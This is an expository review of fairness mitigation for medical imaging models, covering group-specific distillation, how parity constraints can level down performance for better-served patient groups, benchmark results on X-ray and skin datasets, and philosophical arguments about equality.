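Xu and colleagues say that fully separate models need proportionally more computing resources, but they give no training times. SPARE requires a final model for each group, the preliminary networks, and a search for the smallest changes to every training image. Sharing about half the layers reduces the computation and keeps at least 70% of the gain in F1 for every group. Xu and colleagues still consider it infeasible to train a model for every combination of sex, race and age, and suggest clustering patients into a few representative groups.

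*Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents FairMoE, a related method that avoids strict assignment to groups. FairMoE is a network whose layers contain several alternative parts, called experts. It sends each image to the expert that suits it best, regardless of the patient's group label. This should help patients near the boundary between groups. The paper reports that FairMoE was substantially more accurate than earlier fairness methods and scored similarly to them on fairness measures.

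### Learning from group-specific teachers

FairDi combines the knowledge of group-specific models into a single model, so a hospital can use it without knowing a patient's group. *Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train it in three stages.

They first train a shared network on all patients, with extra weight on images that the network gets wrong and on groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern. Next, they freeze everything except the last layer and train a new last layer for each group on that group's images alone. The resulting models are the teachers. Finally, they train another last layer, the student, on everyone's images with the following objective:

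loss = λτ² × (difference between student and teacher) + (1 − λ) × (weighted diagnostic loss)

For each image, training compares the student's scores with those of the teacher for that patient's group, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Setting τ to 1.5 makes the teacher's scores less extreme. With λ at 0.95, the student learns mostly from the teachers and only a little from the labels.

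The table shows the average AUROC over 11 combinations of dataset and trait, covering skin images, retinal images and chest X-rays. "Shared network's method" means using only the weighting from the first stage.

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Shared network's method | FairDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.898 | 0.914 |
| Worst-served group | 0.808 | 0.813 | 0.882 | 0.905 |
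| Gap between groups | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

More than half of FairDi's improvement on the skin dataset HAM10000 came before the teachers had any role. Ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.889. FairDi's first stage, which also pasted patches of images into one another to add variety, raised this to 0.930, and the student reached 0.956.

On PAPILA, a retinal dataset, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.845 for women and 0.827 for men. The first stage of FairDi raised these to 0.947 and 0.919, and the student model from the last stage reached 0.951 and 0.986. The last stage also widened the gap between the sexes from 0.029 to 0.035. The ordinary model had the smallest gap but the lowest AUROC for both sexes.

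FairDi needs less computation than fully separate networks. Training on HAM10000 took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor if the two teachers trained in parallel, compared with about 20 minutes for ordinary training. Both models took the same time to diagnose an image. Each teacher saves computation by adjusting only about 500 of the network's 11 million parameters. As a result, it can change how much each existing image feature counts for its group, but it can't learn a new feature that only its group's images would reveal.

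Developers must also choose the groups in advance. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (2026) that optimising for one visible trait at a time, such as sex or age, can overlook hidden groups of patients whose images look alike and account for more of the model's errors.

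## What levelling down is and why parity constraints produce it

A fairness penalty is meant to improve a model for the worse-served group, but training may instead shrink the gap between groups by making the model worse for the better-served one. *The unfairness of fair machine learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2024; preprint 2023) gives the standard account of this problem. It defines levelling down as closing a gap by making every group worse off, or by lowering better-performing groups to the level of the worst, where the loss is not causally linked to a gain for another group.

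Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B, and a developer makes the two rates equal. Patients can lose from this in three ways:

- One group loses and nobody gains. The model now finds 80% of cancers in both groups.
- Every group loses. The model now finds 75% in both groups.
- One group's loss pays for another's gain. The model now finds 85% in both groups, and it could not have improved for B without getting worse for A.

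When A's loss makes B's gain possible, the result is a trade-off rather than levelling down, although people may still disagree about whether it is worth making. In the earlier example, a shadow means low risk in one group and high risk in the other, so a single shared score can move closer to B's true risk only by moving away from A's.

Even if both groups end up at 85%, though, the trade-off may not have been necessary. If B could have made the same gain while A kept its old result, A's loss is levelling down, even though B gained. Some definitions leave out this case. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which discusses online advertising, counts only cases in which enforcing fairness harms some group and benefits none.

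### A worked example with 2,000 cancers

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients with cancer and 9,000 without. As in the earlier threshold example, the hospital considers a missed cancer nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so it flags everyone with a risk of at least 10%. The model's scores match real risks in both groups, but it distinguishes patients with cancer from those without better in A. It finds 900 cancers in A and 800 in B.

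The table compares three ways to equalise these numbers by giving each group its own threshold, and one change that leaves them unequal. The harm column counts nine points for each missed cancer and one for each false alarm. The false-alarm figures are rounded and were calculated by assuming the model's underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| | Cancers found in A | False alarms in A | Cancers found in B | False alarms in B | Total harm |
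|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 900 | 900 | 800 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Parity at 800 | 800 | 380 | 800 | 1,800 | 5,780 |
| Parity at 850 | 850 | 570 | 850 | 2,330 | 5,600 |
| Parity at 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 3,100 | 5,800 |
| Lower threshold for B only | 900 | 900 | 850 | 2,330 | 5,480 |

Parity at 800 is levelling down if the measure is cancers found, because the hospital misses 100 more cancers in A and finds no more in B. Parity at 900 is levelling up on the same measure, because the hospital finds 100 more cancers in B and no fewer in A. However, B's patients also get 1,300 more false alarms.

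To reach parity at 850, the hospital made two separate changes. It raised A's threshold from a risk of 10% to about 17%, which lost 50 detections in A, and it lowered B's to about 7%, which gained 50 in B. Raising A's threshold closed the rest of the gap but found no more cancers in B. The last row of the table shows that the hospital could have lowered only B's threshold and found the same 850 cancers in B, without missing 50 more in A.

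The same thresholds would be a trade-off if every flagged patient needed a follow-up scan and the hospital could provide only 4,600. Parity at 850 would require about that many. Lowering B's threshold while leaving A's unchanged would require about 4,980, so the hospital could find the extra cancers in B only by scanning fewer patients in A. Whether a loss is necessary therefore depends on the hospital's alternatives, and a hospital that could easily buy more scans can't really claim that it is.

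Whether a change counts as levelling down also depends on the measure. Raising A's threshold to reach parity at 800 spares 520 healthy patients in A a false alarm, so A would gain if the measure were the false positive rate. Under the hospital's weights, the 100 extra missed cancers outweigh this benefit, but if a hospital considered a miss only five times as harmful as a false alarm, the two would roughly cancel out.

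The choice of measure matters for B as well. At 850, the 50 extra detections in B remove 450 points of harm, but the extra false alarms add 530. B's sensitivity improves, but total harm rises slightly in both B and A. By that measure, parity at 850 makes every group worse off, because a threshold of 10% already minimised the harm in each group. A claim that a technique levels down, or that it doesn't, should therefore specify the measure.

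### Why a parity constraint lowers the better-served group

Equal opportunity doesn't set the level of the shared sensitivity, so 80%, 85% and 90% all satisfy it in the example. Mittelstadt and colleagues also stress that a developer can reach parity without making the model worse for the better-served group. Another criterion has to determine the shared sensitivity, and in practice it is usually overall accuracy or some other average.

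Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied bail decisions in which an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released. They proved that the best rule that satisfies either demographic parity or equal false positive rates detains everyone whose risk is above a cut-off that differs by group. Without a parity requirement, the best rule uses the same cut-off for everyone.

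Their theorem doesn't cover equal sensitivity, but a newer one does. In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) prove that if the decision-maker knows each person's group, the best rule under any of these parity measures raises the threshold for the group with the higher rate and lowers it for the other, unless the original rule already meets the requirement. This holds for any algorithm and for any data that meet a technical condition, so levelling down of this kind isn't a sign of poor engineering.

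The reason is that reclassifying patients close to the threshold does the least harm. When the hospital raises A's threshold from 10% to 17%, about 380 patients in A lose their flag, and about 50 of them have cancer. By the hospital's weights, withdrawing the flag from someone with a risk just over 10% does almost no harm on average, because the risk of a missed cancer is nearly balanced by the chance of avoiding a false alarm. Withdrawing it from someone with a risk of 25% does much more harm. The total harm therefore grows faster than the distance the threshold moves, so two short moves do less harm than one long one.

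In the example, closing the whole gap by raising A's threshold adds 380 points of harm, and closing it by lowering B's adds 400. Bringing both groups to 850 adds only 120 in A and 80 in B. The best common level is about 855, so an algorithm that minimises harm under equal sensitivity will take detections away from A even though improving B doesn't require it. It does so because fewer detections in A satisfy the constraint just as well as more detections in B.

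Maximizing plain accuracy can push the shared sensitivity much lower, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and healthy patients here outnumber ill ones by nine to one. The most accurate thresholds would find about 660 cancers in A and 320 in B without a parity constraint, and about 450 in each group if sensitivity had to be equal. With equal sensitivity, both groups would fare much worse than under the hospital's original thresholds, mostly because of the goal and partly because of the constraint.

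In the bail study, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records from Broward County, Florida, to estimate the effects of requiring equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants while keeping the share detained at 30%. About 14% of those detained would be people whom the safest rule would have released, and an equal number of riskier defendants would go free. The researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 7%. These figures come from one county and one kind of decision, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in medicine.

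The effect of a parity constraint is less predictable when the model doesn't know a patient's group. Any change in how the model classifies one kind of image then affects everyone with such an image. Suppose a faint shadow is common in A and rare in B. If a developer lowers A's sensitivity by making the model ignore faint shadows, it will also miss the few patients in B who have one. Yang, Chang and Chen show that, without group information, a parity constraint can help or harm either group, or help or harm both, depending on the data.

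Parity constraints can also cause levelling down outside diagnosis. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes simulations of an online advertising platform that had to show important ads, such as job offers, equally often to two groups. When other advertisers competed strongly for the same users, the platform's cheapest option was to show fewer of these ads to the better-served group, which benefited nobody. This stopped when the platform also had to show as many important ads in total as before.

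Something similar happened after Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed in a legal settlement to reduce differences in who sees ads for opportunities. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta's system reduced these differences on the agreed measures but also made the ads more expensive, so fewer people saw them. The agreed measures did not require Meta to maintain the total number of people who saw the ads.

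Developers can prevent some levelling down through how they define the fairness goal. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares two goals in a mathematical model of lending where each group has its own threshold. Minimising the difference between the groups can lower the better-served group's acceptance rate, but minimising the losses of whichever group does worst never lowers any group's rate, because rejecting more people in one group can't help the other.

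### Perfect parity from random answers

A model that tosses a coin for every patient performs equally in both groups but is useless. In the cancer example, it would find about 500 cancers and raise about 4,500 false alarms in each group, which satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds. A model that flags every patient also satisfies both criteria, as does one that flags nobody.

If coin tosses replace only a share r of the model's answers, each group's sensitivity becomes:

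new sensitivity = (1 − r) × old sensitivity + r × 50%

Coin tosses detect cancers at the same rate in both groups, so the gap shrinks to (1 − r) times its original size. When r is one half, the model finds 700 cancers in A and 650 in B, and the gap falls from 100 cancers to 50. Ferrante and Echeveste therefore suggest comparing any new mitigation technique with this trivial one.

Lowering only B's threshold to find 850 cancers also leaves a gap of 50. The two changes look equal if only the gap is reported, although this one finds 1,750 cancers in total and the other finds 1,350. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise reporting only the gap because readers can't tell whether anyone gained or who lost.

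A report that gives both the gap and the overall average can still hide losses in one group. In the example, the original model finds 1,700 of 2,000 cancers, and so does a model with parity at 850 per group. A developer could truthfully report that the gap had fallen from 10 percentage points to zero while overall sensitivity had stayed at 85%, without revealing that the hospital would now miss 50 cancers in group A that it used to find. Ferrante and Echeveste advise researchers to report the average and the results for both the better-served and the worse-served group, before and after the change.

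Reporting only the worse-served group's sensitivity has a similar weakness. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that a model can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everyone. They prefer to look at accuracy in the group where it is lowest, which is harder to inflate this way. In screening, even that accuracy can mislead, because a model that flags nobody is correct for 90% of patients when only 10% are ill.

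### Early demonstrations outside medicine

Levelling down became prominent in research on fair algorithms in 2022 and 2023, mainly through studies of faces and standard datasets. These studies are now partly of historical interest because they tested the networks and techniques of the time. None of them shows what happens with medical images, which the next section covers.

Mittelstadt and colleagues used Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 to demonstrate levelling down. Developers use these free software packages, started at Microsoft and IBM, to measure gaps between groups and enforce parity. The demonstrations matter because a developer might reasonably trust such standard tools to improve the model for someone. They show that the tools can level down, but not how often this happens in practice.

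Zietlow and colleagues tested more techniques on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. They trained networks to recognise features such as glasses and compared the results for people labelled male and those not. The techniques included oversampling, adversarial training, a fairness penalty and synthetic images. Averaged over 13 features, the existing techniques reduced accuracy for both groups, and more so for the better-served group. The gap in sensitivity shrank, so the techniques had worked by the usual standard, but going back to the unmodified network would have been a Pareto improvement in accuracy.

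The researchers attribute this to memorisation, which also affects fairness penalties and group DRO. A large network can fit nearly every training image, so it satisfies a parity constraint on those images without the constraint changing anything. A small model still makes errors on its training data, which the constraint can shift from one group to another.

In terms of the three sources of error, Zietlow and colleagues argue that bias and irreducible error almost vanish for such a network, which leaves:

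gap on new images ≈ |V(A) − V(B)|

Here V is a group's estimator variance. A constraint on the training images gives the network no information about this variance. The researchers suspect that the techniques narrow the gap by accident, for instance by adding noise to training, adding unsuitable synthetic images or stopping training early. All of these can make a network worse for everyone, and performance can fall further for the better-served group.

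The explanation is convincing for variance, but its claim that irreducible error vanishes is more plausible for photographs of faces than for X-rays. Almost anyone can see whether a person is wearing glasses, but two patients with nearly identical X-rays may differ in whether they are ill.

If variance is the problem, more varied training images should help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to create them by blending similar faces, and this was the only approach in their tests that improved accuracy for the worse-served group. With 10,000 training photographs, accuracy for that group rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the gap in sensitivity grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Anyone who judged the technique by the gap would have rejected it. In the main comparison, however, sensitivity fell.

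The benefit was larger when the researchers divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the feature in question, and trained on 160,000 photographs. Accuracy in the lowest group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so at least one other group became less accurate, which the researchers regard as a real trade-off between groups.

Smaller models behave differently. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight techniques on tabular data, such as records of income, credit and health-care needs. Of 256 combinations of technique and task, 142 significantly raised sensitivity for the disadvantaged group and 130 significantly lowered it for the advantaged group. The models still had an average error of 9% on their training data, so the constraints had errors to redistribute between groups. This fits the explanation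 by Zietlow and colleagues, but the two studies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

A follow-up experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues suggests that much of the advantaged group's loss was unnecessary, although they call their result a zero-sum trade-off. They applied the best of the eight techniques only to the disadvantaged group's predictions. Compared with applying it to everyone, this left the disadvantaged group's sensitivity statistically no different in 31 of 32 tasks and higher in the remaining one. The advantaged group's sensitivity was higher in 16 tasks and lower in one.

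By the definition above, the advantaged group's loss under the original technique was levelling down, unless the number of favourable decisions was strictly limited. Avoiding that loss raised the share of people with a favourable decision by only about one percentage point. But the selective version did worse on the standard fairness measures, with a larger gap in selection rates in 16 of the 32 tasks, because the advantaged group kept the favourable decisions that the original technique had removed.

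## What happened to each group when mitigation was tested

Levelling down had been demonstrated on faces and tabular records, but those results did not show whether it also happens with medical images. Since 2022, several teams have compared mitigation techniques on X-rays, skin photographs and scans. The broadest comparisons found that careful ordinary training did about as well as most specialised methods. In some studies, a gap between groups closed because the model got worse for everyone. Others published too little to show which groups gained and which lost.

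### Equal error rates in chest X-ray models

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues ran what they believed was the first comparison of this kind on medical images. They trained networks on 376,206 images from MIMIC-CXR and 222,792 from CheXpert, with separate models for "no finding", pneumothorax and fracture. They compared patients by sex, age and race (white, Black or other).

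Their baseline was balanced training, which shows the network the same number of images from each group. This simple method is a demanding baseline because it sometimes beat both ordinary training and separate models for each group, especially on AUROC. Three methods that aim to help the worst-served group, including group DRO, did not beat it on any measure. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work led by Stephen Pfohl also found that group DRO did not significantly help the worst-served group on tabular data.

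The researchers then tested three methods that push a model towards equalised odds. One uses an adversary, and two penalise differences between the groups' scores. Each has a penalty weight λ, and all three are the same as balanced training when λ is zero. As λ rose in the "no finding" model, the only gains for any race group were in sensitivity, and these came with matching losses in specificity. At high values of λ, the gaps in error rates disappeared, but AUROC fell sharply and calibration became much worse.

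This is clear levelling down, because balanced training had ranked patients better in every group and the loss helped nobody. The study shows each group's results only in graphs, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The harm also depended on λ, the weight given to the parity penalty. When the researchers chose λ based on the AUROC of the worst-served group, they got weak penalties that hardly changed the gaps.

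Retraining was probably the wrong remedy for this gap. The ordinary model's AUROC and calibration did not differ significantly between Black and white patients, but its error rates at a shared threshold did. This pattern suggests that the gap came from the shared threshold, which a hospital can change without retraining the model.

Labelling errors may have caused part of the age gap. A radiologist on the team read 1,200 reports that software had labelled "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the models also did worst. Petersen and colleagues based their warning about noisy labels in the oldest patients on this evidence.

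### How the choice of model affects the result

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) extended the comparison to ten public datasets of X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images, and CT and MRI scans. They trained over 7,000 models to compare ten mitigation methods with ordinary training, and measured each model's overall AUROC, the gap between groups and the AUROC of the worst-served group. No method was significantly better than ordinary training.

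This result does not prove that the methods have no effect, because many of the datasets were small. The largest had 370,955 images, but half had 550 or fewer, and the smallest had 110 brain scans. A test that used only some of those 110 scans and split them by age or sex could easily miss a large benefit or harm.

The more useful finding is that the rule developers use to choose among trained models can make a considerable difference to the worst-served group. Developers usually train a method many times with different settings and keep one of the resulting models. The invented example below shows how three rules that Zong and colleagues compared could each select a different model.

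| | AUROC in group A (90% of patients) | AUROC in group B | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | Best overall performance |
| Model 2 | 0.885 | 0.830 | Closest to the best result for each group |
| Model 3 | 0.840 | 0.835 | Best result for the worst-served group |

The second rule takes the best AUROC that any model reached in each group, here 0.900 and 0.835, and selects the model closest to that pair. In this example, the third rule selects the model with the smallest gap, but compared with model 2, that model lowers group A's AUROC by 0.045 and raises group B's by only 0.005.

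All three models could come from ordinary training. A researcher who selected the baseline by the first rule and a new method by the third could therefore report a benefit that came entirely from the difference in selection rules. Zong and colleagues found that earlier studies used different rules or did not clearly state which they used, so some of the published gains may have arisen this way.

### Results at new hospitals

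Hospitals often use models trained on another hospital's patients. Zong and colleagues tested this situation by training chest X-ray models on either CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR and testing them on the other. They did the same for brain models, using scans from MRI machines with two different magnetic field strengths. Again, no mitigation method was significantly better than ordinary training.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* used six chest X-ray datasets from around the world, as well as skin and eye images. The fairness gains from removing shortcuts did not carry over to new settings.

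One possible reason is that a correction can fit the original hospital too closely. Suppose a model's scores for group B are 0.2 too low at one hospital, so the developer raises them by 0.2. If the original scores were already right at a second hospital, the correction will cause extra false alarms in group B there. A hospital therefore can't rely on the gap between groups that a developer publishes and has to check each group's results on its own patients.

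### Methods that helped without harming a group

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of levelling up. It checks whether 13 methods can narrow a gap between groups without making the model worse for any of them. Only two of its seven datasets are medical, and in both the model has to distinguish malignant from benign conditions. HAM10000 contains about 10,000 magnified images of skin lesions, which the researchers divided by whether the patient was under or over 60. They divided Fitzpatrick-17k, one of the skin collections used to test SPARE, into lighter and darker skin. The other five datasets contain pictures of people, mostly faces, or of birds.

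The researchers tuned the ordinary model thoroughly before comparing it with specialised methods. Using a pretrained network and choosing the right optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's numbers, mattered more than the network's depth. Papers that use the same settings for every method can therefore make a new method look good by comparing it with a badly tuned baseline. Most specialised methods did not reliably outperform the tuned model across the seven datasets.

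The table shows AUROC on the medical datasets for ordinary training and six of the methods. Each figure for the better-served group is the published result for the worse-served group plus the published gap.

| | HAM10000, worse-served | HAM10000, better-served | Fitzpatrick-17k, worse-served | Fitzpatrick-17k, better-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ordinary training | 0.847 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.913 |
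| RandAugment | 0.847 | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| Bias Mimicking | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.899 | 0.923 |
| FSCL | 0.859 | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Group DRO | 0.840 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.920 |
| GapReg | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| MCDP | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.905 | 0.934 |

Only Bias Mimicking and FSCL improved performance for both patient groups and narrowed the gap between them on both medical datasets. Bias Mimicking samples the training images so that a patient's group does not predict the diagnosis. FSCL trains the network to represent images with the same diagnosis similarly, whatever the patient's group.

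Tan and colleagues recommend trying RandAugment first. It randomly alters the training images, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours, and does not use group labels. It was the only method that passed their test of helping both groups on all seven datasets. *Drop the shortcuts* also reports that altering training images improved fairness in medical imaging. But on HAM10000, RandAugment's average benefit went entirely to the better-served group, and the gap widened from 4.1 to 5.0 percentage points. Combining it with specialised methods did not consistently help on that dataset.

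Three methods narrowed the gap on HAM10000 but lowered the AUROC of both groups. Two of them, GapReg and MCDP, penalise differences between groups during training. The third, FIS, changes which images the network trains on. MCDP lowered AUROC the most, by 4.4 percentage points for the worse-served group and 5.4 for the better-served group. On Fitzpatrick-17k, however, MCDP raised the AUROC of both groups by about 2 points. Whether a method levels down can therefore depend on the data, so a test on one dataset is not enough to recommend or reject it.

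Many of these differences could be due to chance. The figures are averages of five runs, and on HAM10000 the ordinary model's result for the worse-served group had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, variation between runs could explain Bias Mimicking's gain of 1.8 points and the losses from GapReg and FIS, but not MCDP's loss. The gains on Fitzpatrick-17k are more convincing because the runs varied less.

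The test sets are also small. A tenth of HAM10000 is about 1,000 images, of which about 140 are malignant. If each age group had half of the malignant images, the AUROC for either group would have a standard error of about 3 points.

Chance also affects the results when settings are chosen on a separate set of validation images. Tan and colleagues looked for versions of each method that beat the ordinary model in both groups on those images. A method called DFR, which retrains only the network's last layer, had such a version on all seven datasets, but it helped both groups on the test images in only two.

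The parity scores can be even more misleading. On HAM10000, MCDP scored over 99 out of 100 for both demographic parity and equalised odds, the highest of any method. If skin cancer is more common in the older group, as one would expect, a model can satisfy both measures only by flagging ill and healthy patients at the same rate, for instance by flagging nobody. The near-perfect scores therefore suggest the model was almost useless at its decision threshold.

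OxonFair, a method that adjusts thresholds after training, scored almost as high on both parity measures. Its overall AUROC was about the same as the ordinary model's, but AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the classifications patients would receive at the adjusted thresholds may have been much worse.

### General-purpose vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested CLIP and BLIP-2, which match images with text, without training them on the medical datasets. On HAM10000, a bias-corrected version of CLIP had the smallest gap of any model, at 2.2 percentage points, about half that of the tuned ordinary model. But its overall AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model.

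On Fitzpatrick-17k, uncorrected CLIP had an AUROC of 0.70 and a gap of 2.3 points, compared with 0.90 and 2.9 points for the ordinary model. The correction that had narrowed CLIP's gap on HAM10000 widened it to 4.7 points here and did not raise overall AUROC.

CLIP and BLIP-2 are from 2021 and 2023 and were not built for diagnosis, so these results are weak evidence about current medical models. CheXzero, which was built for chest X-rays, had larger gaps than radiologists in the tests described earlier.

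Tan and colleagues tested larger vision-language models, such as Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, only on the non-medical datasets, because these models do not give the calibrated probabilities needed for AUROC. Larger versions were usually more accurate but did not consistently have smaller gaps between groups. The choice of model family made more difference than model size.

### Equal flagging rates for skin lesions

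In *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, Rocha and Krohling (2026) compared mitigation at three stages, alone and in combination, on datasets of 1,474, 1,163 and 913 skin lesions. They did not change the image network, which estimated the chance that a lesion was malignant. A second classifier combined this estimate with clinical information such as the patient's age and, in two datasets, the size of the lesion.

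Three mitigation methods were applied to that second step. The first resampled the data, the second used an adversary to remove information about the patient's group, and the third adjusted the finished predictions towards demographic parity. The table shows how the third method affected differences between women and men when the second classifier was a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of healthy patients the model leaves unflagged.

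| | PAD-UFES-20 | HIBA | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy before | 83.7% | 83.9% | 68.9% |
| Balanced accuracy after | 81.8% | 79.2% | 69.3% |
| Gap in share flagged before | 9.5 points | 16.3 points | 13.2 points |
| Gap in share flagged after | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap in sensitivity before | 8.3 points | 13.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Gap in sensitivity after | 2.6 points | 8.6 points | 8.5 points |

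The gap in the share flagged almost disappeared on every dataset, which is what the method directly enforces. On HIBA, however, balanced accuracy fell by 4.7 points, so the model must have got worse at recognising ill or healthy patients of at least one sex. On MIDAS, the gap in sensitivity grew, although the results varied a lot between runs and the test set contained only about 150 lesions.

Rocha and Krohling report gaps and overall accuracy but not separate results for women and men, so the loss on HIBA may have been levelling down, or one sex may have benefited. They still ranked this adjustment first on each dataset, alone or with resampling, because their ranking counts four parity measures alongside five measures of accuracy, although demographic parity is a doubtful goal for diagnosis.

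The results were more promising for skin type on PAD-UFES-20, where resampling combined with the final adjustment reduced the gap in sensitivity between lighter and darker skin from 19.5 to 4.2 points, while balanced accuracy fell by only half a point. But the remaining gap had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across runs, and again the study does not report whether the worse-served group gained or the better-served group lost.

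The comparison also put the unmitigated model at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the settings for the combination of all three methods and reused them for every other version. Even so, no mitigated version had higher balanced accuracy than the best unmitigated one on HIBA or MIDAS.

### Correcting the image before the diagnosis

Software can also affect a gap between patient groups before the diagnostic model receives the image. Reconstruction models turn a noisy low-dose X-ray or a fast MRI scan into a clearer picture. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) ran three such models on X-rays from CheXpert and on brain scans from 501 patients with tumours. They then passed the results to diagnostic models that they had trained on the original images.

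Reconstruction barely changed overall diagnostic performance, but it widened the gap between the sexes by a median of 24%. That gap, measured as the larger of the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate, had averaged about 5 percentage points in the diagnostic models, so a 24% increase adds only about 1.2 points. The gap between age groups was about 17 points before reconstruction.

The researchers then tried reweighting and an equalised-odds penalty, applying both only to the reconstruction models. The median increase in the sex gap fell from 24% to 10.6% with reweighting and to 7.6% with the penalty, so the gap was typically still a little wider than on the original images. On chest X-rays, average AUROC changed by less than 0.1%.

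On the brain scans, diagnostic and outlining performance fell by an average of 2.0% with reweighting and 2.9% with the penalty. The penalty narrowed most of the gaps in outlining tumours, but neither method consistently narrowed the gaps in classifying them. The test set had only about 100 patients, and the main results report gaps and averages instead of each group's performance, so it is unclear which groups' performance fell. Wohlrapp and colleagues advise developers to correct the diagnostic model first, which makes sense because most of the gap arises there.

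### How often levelling down was shown

Two of the six main comparisons show a gap closing while every group did worse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, this happened with all three methods whose penalties they gradually increased, but the gaps vanished only at strong settings. In the study by Tan and colleagues, it happened with three of 13 methods on HAM10000 and with none on Fitzpatrick-17k. Only MCDP's losses were clearly larger than the variation between runs.

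With GapReg on Fitzpatrick-17k, the worse-served group gained 0.1 points and the better-served group lost about 1 point, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the better-served group did worse. This could be a milder case of levelling down, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

In the skin-lesion study and the brain-scan part of the reconstruction study, levelling down is suspected but not confirmed. For the HIBA dataset, the researchers could have settled the question by reporting sensitivity and the false positive rate for women and for men, before and after the adjustment. They must have had these numbers, because calculating the gaps requires them. The main findings of *MEDFAIR* and *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* are about whether mitigation beats ordinary training and whether its benefits last, not how often a gap closed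 because one group's results got worse.

Evidence of levelling up has a different weakness, because some of it comes from tests that inventors ran on their own methods. SPARE, for example, raised every group's scores in its inventors' tests, but none of the benchmarks here included it. Specialised methods have generally done less well in independent tests, so SPARE's gains need confirmation against a baseline that someone else has tuned.

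## The argument against levelling down, and defences of equality

In some tests on medical images, the gap between groups closed because the model got worse for every group. Few people would want that result, but a developer who adopts a parity measure has already accepted that equality matters to some degree. If a gap is bad in itself, closing it seems to be good in at least one way, whoever is made worse off. Philosophers debated this long before anyone raised it about diagnostic models, but they were mostly concerned with welfare or wealth, so their conclusions apply only partly to error rates.

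### Parfit's objection

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1991) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. A telic egalitarian believes that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, whatever the cause. A deontic egalitarian believes that inequality is unjust when it results from wrongdoing, and that this is why people should aim for equality. The two disagree about inequalities that nobody caused. If a disease is harder to see in women's X-rays for purely anatomical reasons, a telic egalitarian regrets the resulting difference in health, but a deontic egalitarian objects only if somebody acted wrongly, for example by refusing to pay for a better test.

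Parfit directs his levelling-down objection at telic egalitarians. It has three steps:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is an improvement in one respect, even if all that happens is that the better off lose.
2. No change is an improvement in any respect if it is better for no one.
3. So inequality is not bad in itself.

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, illustrates the objection with a population in which half the people have a welfare of 100 and half have 150. If a disaster leaves everyone at 99, everyone is worse off but the inequality is gone, so a telic egalitarian must call the disaster, in Parfit's words, "in one way welcome". Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* gives the harsher example of blinding everyone who can see. This would end the inequality between sighted and blind people, but many find it abominable to suggest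 that it would be an improvement in even one respect.

### Whether equality always gains when the better off lose

Christiano and Braynen (2008), in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, reject the first step. They think it rests on a purely structural idea of equality, in which all that matters is whether people have the same amount. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recounts their example of a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If equality meant only sameness, it would favour letting all three drown over saving two.

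Under their own principle, a state of affairs is more unjust the further it is from an ideal. The ideal is an equal division of the total welfare in the available distribution with the highest average. In O'Neill's example, the ideal would be 125 for everyone. Before the disaster, half the population falls short of that by 25 points, and afterwards everyone falls short by 26, so the disaster has made things less just.

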